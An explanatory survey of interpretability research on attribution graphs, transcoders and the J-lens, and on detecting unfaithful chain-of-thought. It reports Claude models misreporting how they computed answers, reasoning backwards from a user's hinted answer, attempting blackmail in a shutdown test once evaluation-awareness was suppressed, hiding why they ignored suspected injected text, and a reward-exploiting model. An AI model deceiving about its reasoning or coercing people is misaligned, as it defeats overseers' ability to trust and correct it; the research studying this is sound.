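Adding small numbers is a good test because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which pairs activated each feature. The plots corrected several labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, one feature represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had thought it represented any sum ending in 5.

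The graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the size of the answer and its last digit:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one number is near 36, the other near 60 | one number ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Lookup | add something near 36 to something near 60 | add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

Both results feed into features for a sum ending in 95 and into the output. The last-digit path supports 85, 95 and 105 alike, while the size path supports numbers around 92. Only 95 gets strong support from both. (A further path estimates the size a little more precisely.)

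The lookup stage is necessary because no feature can go straight from the two numbers to their sum. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose one feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The combined total for those two pairs is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers contribute. If both of the first two pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

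Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should produce 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

The model uses the same lookup feature outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict 1995 as the year. A volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so the year here is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

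They also traced the answer in the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1. They found the same features as in the short prompt, so the model had not switched to the method taught in school. A carry would make the tens digit depend on the ones digits, but disrupting the last-digit path barely affected the estimate near 92. This is better evidence against the model's account than failing to find a carry, since one might have been hidden in the error nodes.

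### From Dallas to Austin

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital then promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

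To test the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that were not US states required a stronger intervention.

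*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a graph directly explains the substitute, and explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful to it. It compares the substitute to the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of another species. The objection is sound, but it applies less to the swap experiment, because the original network produced "Sacramento". The experiment is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state.

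### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, choosing a suitable word only at the end of the line.

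Those features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. Suppressing them led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" at the line break could also change the last word, but adding it at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. One of the lines with the "rabbit" features added ended in "hare" instead.

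The finished couplet contains "rabbit" but doesn't show that the model had selected it seven words earlier or that "habit" had been an alternative. Features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some planned words.

The library released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets others draw attribution graphs for open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used this method to study planning in open models, with a separate transcoder for each layer, and traced at most the 7,500 most influential features. Researchers have also repeated the rhyme experiment with quite different tools.

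### One real calculation and two false ones

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three chains of thought with the computation behind them. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it using the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote.

In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. The researchers could not rule out a computation that their method missed, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines.

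They then gave it the cosine problem again and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. This time the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, 0.8 came from the 4 in the user's message and the 5 the model was about to multiply by, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely.

With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Someone checking the chain of thought with a calculator could easily have accepted the step, even though the model had not calculated a cosine.

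Comparing the model's text outputs would have revealed the hint's influence without access to the network. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem always ended at the new suggestion, while on the square-root problem it still got 8 for the root of 64. The graph shows, from a single run, how the hint produced the false step. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and they acknowledge that a real audit would be harder. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer.

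### When a graph explains little

These published examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published examples, they recovered only a small fraction of the mechanism. They conclude that failing to find a problem in a model using this method would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

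Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's response to a request for malware in which the user had scrambled the spelling to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell how it had recognised the request.

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why these features are off, but the graphs normally include only active features.

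The features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Grouping features by hand gets around this, but the groups depend partly on the researchers' judgment and may contain different features on the next prompt.

The interventions are a less strict test than they sound. Researchers usually perturb a whole group of features and check only the direction of the effect. They also try the intervention at several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Some of the changes they measure in other features follow automatically from how the intervention is done, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

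### Explaining where attention goes

Holding attention fixed makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't show why the model attended to particular words, which is the most important step in many answers. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

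In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to such cases. An attention head scores each pair of positions by combining the activation $x_i$ at the position that takes information with the activation $x_j$ at the position that supplies it. If each activation is a sum of features with strengths $a$ and directions $d$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

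$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{s,t} a_s\, a_t\; d_s^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_t .$$

Here $s$ runs over the features at position $i$, $t$ runs over those at position $j$, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. The approximation omits the reconstruction error and constant terms. The largest terms in the sum identify the features that drew the head's attention to a position.

In the Aunt Sally example, one important feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing it from the attention scores of the relevant heads made the model predict generic names for an aunt. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on 1945. When the researchers weakened those features on 1945 and added them to another option, the model chose that option.

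The result was more surprising for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the two concepts, here "banana" and "yellow", fitted together, and others responded when they clashed. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

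The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. It seemed to detect that 23 belonged to a series of numbers five apart, and that this fitted with adding 5. If the model had explained its answer by writing that 18 plus 5 is 23, the explanation would have been true but would not have described how the model checked the sum.

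This extension has drawbacks. To track what information each head carried, Kamath and colleagues returned to ordinary sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, the steps through the MLPs were no longer linear, and their edges may hold only for the prompt studied. Error nodes still obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for all the other positions, which the researchers still had to look through by hand.

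### Is the substitute faithful?

A transcoder can produce the right activations through a different computation from the one the original model uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different steps.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by perturbing features in the original network and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change to the original network and the substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew substantially over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

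Cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps because one feature can write to many layers. Suppose the original network computes Texas from Dallas in layer 10 and Austin from Texas in layer 20. A single Dallas feature could write Texas to layer 10 and Austin directly to layer 20. It would match the activations at both layers, but the graph would show Dallas leading straight to Austin. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one active feature is penalized less than two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical network whose true circuit is known, that the transcoder can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps.

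This casts doubt on part of the Dallas result. Besides the route through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues found direct edges from Dallas to Austin, and took them as a sign that the model also used a shortcut. A transcoder that skipped a step would produce the same edges. The evidence for the route through Texas is much stronger, because the swap to California confirmed it in the original network.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for a broader mismatch in 13 open-source transcoders, each trained on a single layer of a Gemma, Qwen or Llama model. They compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of its MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input number would change each output number. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

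Nearly all of that similarity came from transcoder features that closely copied single neurons. Those features alone also gave a similarity of about 0.3, while all the others together gave about 0.05. The other features were less stable, too. When the researchers trained two million-feature transcoders from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

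Neurons may be a better basis for tracing than researchers had assumed. Ameisen and colleagues had found them clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, then added a simple linear correction to the output of the most active neurons. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, though they matched the MLP's output less closely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the transcoder features that mattered for addition were also copies of neurons, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

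Transcoders still had an advantage for narrow concepts. The best transcoder feature for a particular two-word phrase responded to it in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. The Jacobian comparison covers only small changes, and the researchers did not test whether larger interventions would have the predicted effects. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from two small models. A feature with a convincing label may have no counterpart in the original MLP, so each important link in a graph needs its own intervention, though these findings do not show that the Claude graphs are wrong.

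### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from circuits

An experienced researcher can usually understand a graph within an hour or two, and checking it by intervention can take longer, so doing this for every sentence of a long chain of thought is impractical. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) presents CRV, a method intended to automate the work. CRV computes a graph for each step of reasoning and looks for structural differences between sound and faulty steps. Its classifier uses summary statistics, such as the number of active nodes and how densely they are connected, so nobody has to interpret the features.

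In May 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues presented a detector for unfaithful reasoning that requires less computation, in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. For each sentence of the reasoning, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a graph from only those tokens, and a small neural network converts the graph into a vector. A second vector represents the written sentence. The detector links the vectors for all the sentences into two larger graphs, one for the computation and one for the text, and classifies the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance between them is above a threshold.

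They tested it on reasoning written by Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of chains of thought that each method classified correctly. The text judge is a language model that checks the reasoning against detailed criteria.

| Questions | Shen and colleagues | Text judge | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0 | 52.9 | out of memory |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0 | 61.1 | 68.0 |
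| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0 | 73.7 | 63.0 |
| Biology (HLE-Bio) | 78.0 | 70.2 | out of memory |

The last two scores in the detector's column are swapped in another of the paper's tables. Either way, the detector beat both alternatives on every dataset, but it was wrong roughly a fifth to a third of the time.

Compared with CRV, the method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens and used about half the memory. It cut running time by 47% on algebra and 68% on common misconceptions, the two datasets that CRV could handle. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it still needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and a transcoder trained for that model. It also needed labelled examples, and it transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects.

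The comparison with the text judge has the same weakness as Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison between a probe and a text reader. Shen and colleagues trained their detector on labelled chains of thought but gave the judge only instructions. The detector's "text" side is also the average of the model's activations over each sentence at layer 15, so both things it compares come from inside the network. Because training increases the distance between them for examples labelled unfaithful and reduces it for the rest, a large distance doesn't by itself show that the reasoning and the computation disagree.

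The labels are a more basic problem. Human annotators assigned them by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. A detector trained to reproduce those judgments can't show that circuits reveal unfaithfulness a careful reader would miss. Showing that would require examples like the cosine of 0.8, where the written step looks acceptable but an intervention has shown that the model didn't produce it the way the text says.

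## Reading the middle layers as words

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and someone then has to label each feature. But every language model already has a set of labelled directions in its output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can use those rows to turn an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words.

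### The logit lens

The simplest way to do this is the logit lens, which treats the activation after a middle layer as if it had come from the last one. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix, the logit lens calculates

$$\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here "norm" is the network's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

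The explainer *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gave words that could continue almost any sentence, such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" wasn't in the prompt, so the logit lens can pick up an unspoken step, but here it did so only near the end of the network.

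Applying the output matrix to earlier layers works badly because the network doesn't use the same directions to represent concepts in every layer. The direction for "spider" in layer 15 may differ from the one that makes the model write "spider" after layer 34, and the output matrix works only with the second.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It approximates everything the later layers do with a single matrix. For one prompt, the Jacobian (the table of derivatives) $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ relates small changes in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ to changes in the final activation at position $t'$. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and over all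 pairs of positions where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \sum_{t \le t'} \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}} .$$

Here $p$ runs over the pieces of text, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the usual output step:

$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

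The words at the top of the list are those the activation would make the model more likely to say, immediately or later, in an average context. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the derivative from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model uses the direction for in that prompt. Suppose strengthening the Texas direction raises the score of "Austin" by 3 and "Texas" by 1 in a prompt that asks for a capital. In a prompt that asks for the largest city, it raises "Houston" by 3 and "Texas" by 1, and in a news report it raises "Texas" by 2. The averages are 1.3 for "Texas" and 1 each for "Austin" and "Houston". Over a thousand varied prompts, the average effect on any one answer shrinks towards zero, and "Texas" stands out much more clearly.

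On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before it appeared in the logit lens list.

An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. This is the wrong goal for finding intermediate steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question with "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network and listed "Mars" only lower down. The J-lens is worse at predicting the next token than both the tuned lens and the logit lens, but Gurnee and colleagues found it the best at recovering known intermediate steps in all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions.

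Neel Nanda, who reviewed the study at Anthropic's request, attributes the difference from the tuned lens to what each method estimates. The tuned lens is a fitted predictor, so it learns what the final activation usually looks like when the model is processing basketball, including everything the later layers associate with it. A derivative measures only the effect of a very small change, which isn't enough to trigger that further processing. Nanda also credits counting later positions for much of the improvement over the logit lens. "Basketball" is rarely the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear soon after. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically and found that it mostly outputs predictions a short distance ahead, about a small number of concepts.

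There is still little independent evidence that the J-lens beats the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared them on Minerva-7B. In the middle layers, the J-lens found the target in four cases that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens found none that the J-lens missed. This difference is too small to rule out chance ($p = 0.125$). The method is also still changing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a successor by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, which keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

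### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, its row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are many more of these vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum. They chose 25 because, in a typical activation, further vectors improved the match no more than random directions did.

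The J-space part never accounted for more than about 10% of an activation's variance. *J-Space* notes that this doesn't mean it takes up 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information. Variance measures how much the activation's values vary, and a small variation can matter a lot if many later components respond to it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport, the J-space part largely determined which sport it reported. Swapping the rest of the activation rarely changed the report, and never did once the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-space at later layers.

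The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that could be put into words or the lens can't read what is there. In the last few layers, the lists turn into ordinary predictions of the next token. The interesting content lies between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

### Changing an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They found "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it with "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". The swap exchanges the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the strengths are 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", they become 1 and 5.

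They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing the substitute at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the substitute became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use the animal before it has the answer, because swapping spiders for ants took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction partly overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping in ants also inserts a bit of "6", both swaps should start and stop working at the same layers.

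The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split each direction into its J-space part, which typically held 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space strengths at their original values. Most of the effect therefore depended on the small component that the lens reads as words.

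The lens showed a longer chain of steps when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 did so at about 79%, and 49 took over only in the last few layers. To check this without the lens, the researchers changed the intermediate values by adding the average difference between activations for different values, one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer when they did it at around 71% of the depth, and changing the 42 altered it at around 79%.

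In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate value 42 with 63 moved the model's answer towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 moved it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. This is hard to explain unless later layers operate on the intermediate values. However, replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. A reader of the lists would see 21 but not how the model calculated it.

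Swaps often fail, and the success rate varies by category. In another test, the researchers replaced one item with another and asked the model for different facts about it. One swap, from France to China, changed the capital in the model's answers to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for "three" or "four".

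The lists can also differ when the model's text is identical. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Part of this effect is priming, since mentioning a topic or an expression in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. But the prompt never contained nine or seven, so the model must have calculated them.

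### Removing the J-space

If the J-space carries intermediate steps, removing it should damage reasoning more than fluent writing. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, leaving in place those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. Removing them over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets from Sonnet 4.5 became worse than those from an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

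Damaging the model hurt its performance on the GSM8K arithmetic problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold a result internally once it has written it down, which is consistent with the depth argument for written reasoning. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, therefore overstates the damage when it describes the model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

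The design of the test probably exaggerates this difference. The researchers deliberately avoided removing the model's likely next tokens. These include the number 12 when the model writes "so she has 12 left", but not when it answers at once, so in that case they removed the 12. The comparison still suggests that a model depends less on the J-space when it can write out its steps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

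### Information that never becomes a word

A model can use information without representing it in the J-space. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue short passages of several lines, which meant breaking its lines at about the same width as the originals. It did so correctly, but no numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and in one example the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number. The results were similar across eleven passages.

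They ran a related experiment with a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" had appeared in the lists about equally often for all of these tasks. So finding a word in the J-space isn't enough to show that the model is using it from there for the task at hand; showing that requires a swap.

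A model may or may not be able to report information that its text leaves out, and the information's absence from the J-space at one moment doesn't settle whether it can. The model doesn't write "spider", but has it in a form it could put into words. The line width is outside the J-space while the model is breaking lines, yet the model can report it when asked, because the question brings the number into the J-space. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it added 36 and 59, it gave a false account.

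A model can also leave reportable information out of its reply. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its reply with the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared prominently in the J-space, much more than when they supplied the preferred option. In 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had been given, and it never switched to arguing for the one it preferred. Someone reading only the reply would see no sign of the conflict. But the list doesn't show what the "but" was about, or whether it affected anything the model wrote.

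If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say when asked might also change how it behaves when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task to ask for a reflection. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the untrained model had no effect. Nanda liked the training method but thought other theories could have suggested it equally well.

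### Silent suspicion in safety tests

Information that a model could report but doesn't is most useful for checking whether the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one well-known scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lists of words decoded from its middle layers contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

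The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, including "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark". The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Its blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 (7%). In most of the remaining runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

In another audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its reply ignored them and described invented progress in interpretability. The list at a position inside the search results was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it was reading. Its reply did not give this reason.

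The researchers also turned the lists into a crude score for evaluation awareness, based on two words, "fictional" and "simulation". When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell in all eleven sets, and the drop was clear in eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude, so a low score is weak evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

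These examples leave a lot of room for selective reading. Listing ten words at each of 25 layers for every token in a 1,000-token transcript gives 250,000 words, and a determined reader could find something sinister in almost any list that long. Comparisons with an unmodified model are more convincing. One model, trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, had "reward" and "bias" in its lists even on unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the lists for a model without that training, or in the logit lens output for the trained model at the same positions.

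### An outside review

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the study. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, replicated its findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. They report that a coding agent given the paper could do the replication fairly well. They also made a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. It seemed to work reasonably well.

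Nanda thinks the study gives strong evidence that models have a working memory, where many circuits store and retrieve intermediate results. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will be needed. It is efficient to store "basketball" along one direction that any later circuit can read. Some of those circuits make the model output "basketball", so the average derivative should point roughly along that direction. On this view, the J-lens approximates the working memory but is not special, and sparse autoencoders and probes may also reach the same memory.

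He also looked for simpler explanations of the swaps. The direction for Paris might be close to the direction for France plus a general direction for capitals, so a model could reach "Paris" without a second step. He thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate worked at layers where swapping the answer was much less effective. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the replication did not always reproduce this evidence.

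The result he found hardest to explain away came from a simple game. The model saw a series of choices ending in A, learned that the last one had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat or switch. At the final full stop of the prompt, the list contained words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping them changed the model's choice in both directions. The model had no obvious need for a strategy at that full stop to predict the next token, but it evidently used the strategy afterwards to choose a letter.

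Nanda considers the lens better for forming hypotheses than for confirming them. The average derivative is a crude estimate, so the lists will leave out some concepts and include others that the model isn't using. Someone looking for ideas can tolerate these errors because they can check each idea in another way. The prompt injection impressed him because he wouldn't have thought of it from the transcript. Interventions magnify the errors, because removing a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept and also disturbs whatever else the vector includes. He would run the lens early in an investigation of strange behaviour and treat the results as some evidence, but not conclusive.

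Nanda has a more specific doubt about the blackmail test. Removing the directions for "fictional" and "scenario" also makes the model less likely to write those words. If it doesn't write that it is being tested, its later reasoning may change and it may be more likely to attempt blackmail. Banning the words from its output might have the same effect. Nanda still expects a real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test. But the experiment can't separate the effect of changing what the model recognises from the effect of changing what it can write. Banning the words without changing the activations would help separate the two.

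The restriction to single tokens limits both reading and intervening. "Blackmail" showed up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader had to connect. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a longer word. The resulting vectors could detect "photosynthesis" and swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, but they sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even a complete vocabulary would give only a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing which belongs to which.

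Nanda's group found an unexpected way around part of this limit in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that express whole phrases. When a line break followed a line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared. The line looks like prose until the break suggests a poem or a song, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, since the suppression may simply have damaged the model. If it holds up, the lens can sometimes show which operation a model is carrying out as well as the values it is working with.

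Nanda wanted more data on how reliable the lens is, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) provides some. It tested the J-lens on 92 of the two-hop questions released with the original study. The lens identified the unspoken step in 41.3% of them when read over a band of layers fixed in advance, compared with 25.0% for an earlier band and 58.7% for a later one. The rate was 62.0% under the original study's rule, which takes the best rank at any layer, but that rule can't be used on a new case because it requires knowing the right word beforehand. On a second set of items, where the model had to recognise what a passage suggested, the lens succeeded on only 9.8%, even under the original rule.

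### Following the words through a chain of thought

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used the lens to look for unfaithful reasoning in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They examined how the words in the J-space change over a chain of thought, and whether they change differently in faithful and unfaithful chains.

They began with pairs of chains on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. They divided each chain into fifths and calculated the average difference between the faithful and unfaithful activations for each layer and each fifth. They then picked the five words whose J-lens vectors best matched that difference. The most useful words included "text", "provided" and "assess", which suggest attention to what the question said. For a new chain, the detector measures how strongly the activations match these words,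 where in the chain and the network they match, and how steadily the match changes. A linear classifier then uses these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 77% of the chains in the algebra set are labelled faithful, and a detector that approved everything would be right that often.

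| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| J-space paths | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Tracking the answer's probability during the reasoning | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Ordinary probe on the last token of the reasoning | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| Text judge | 0.575 | 0.502 |

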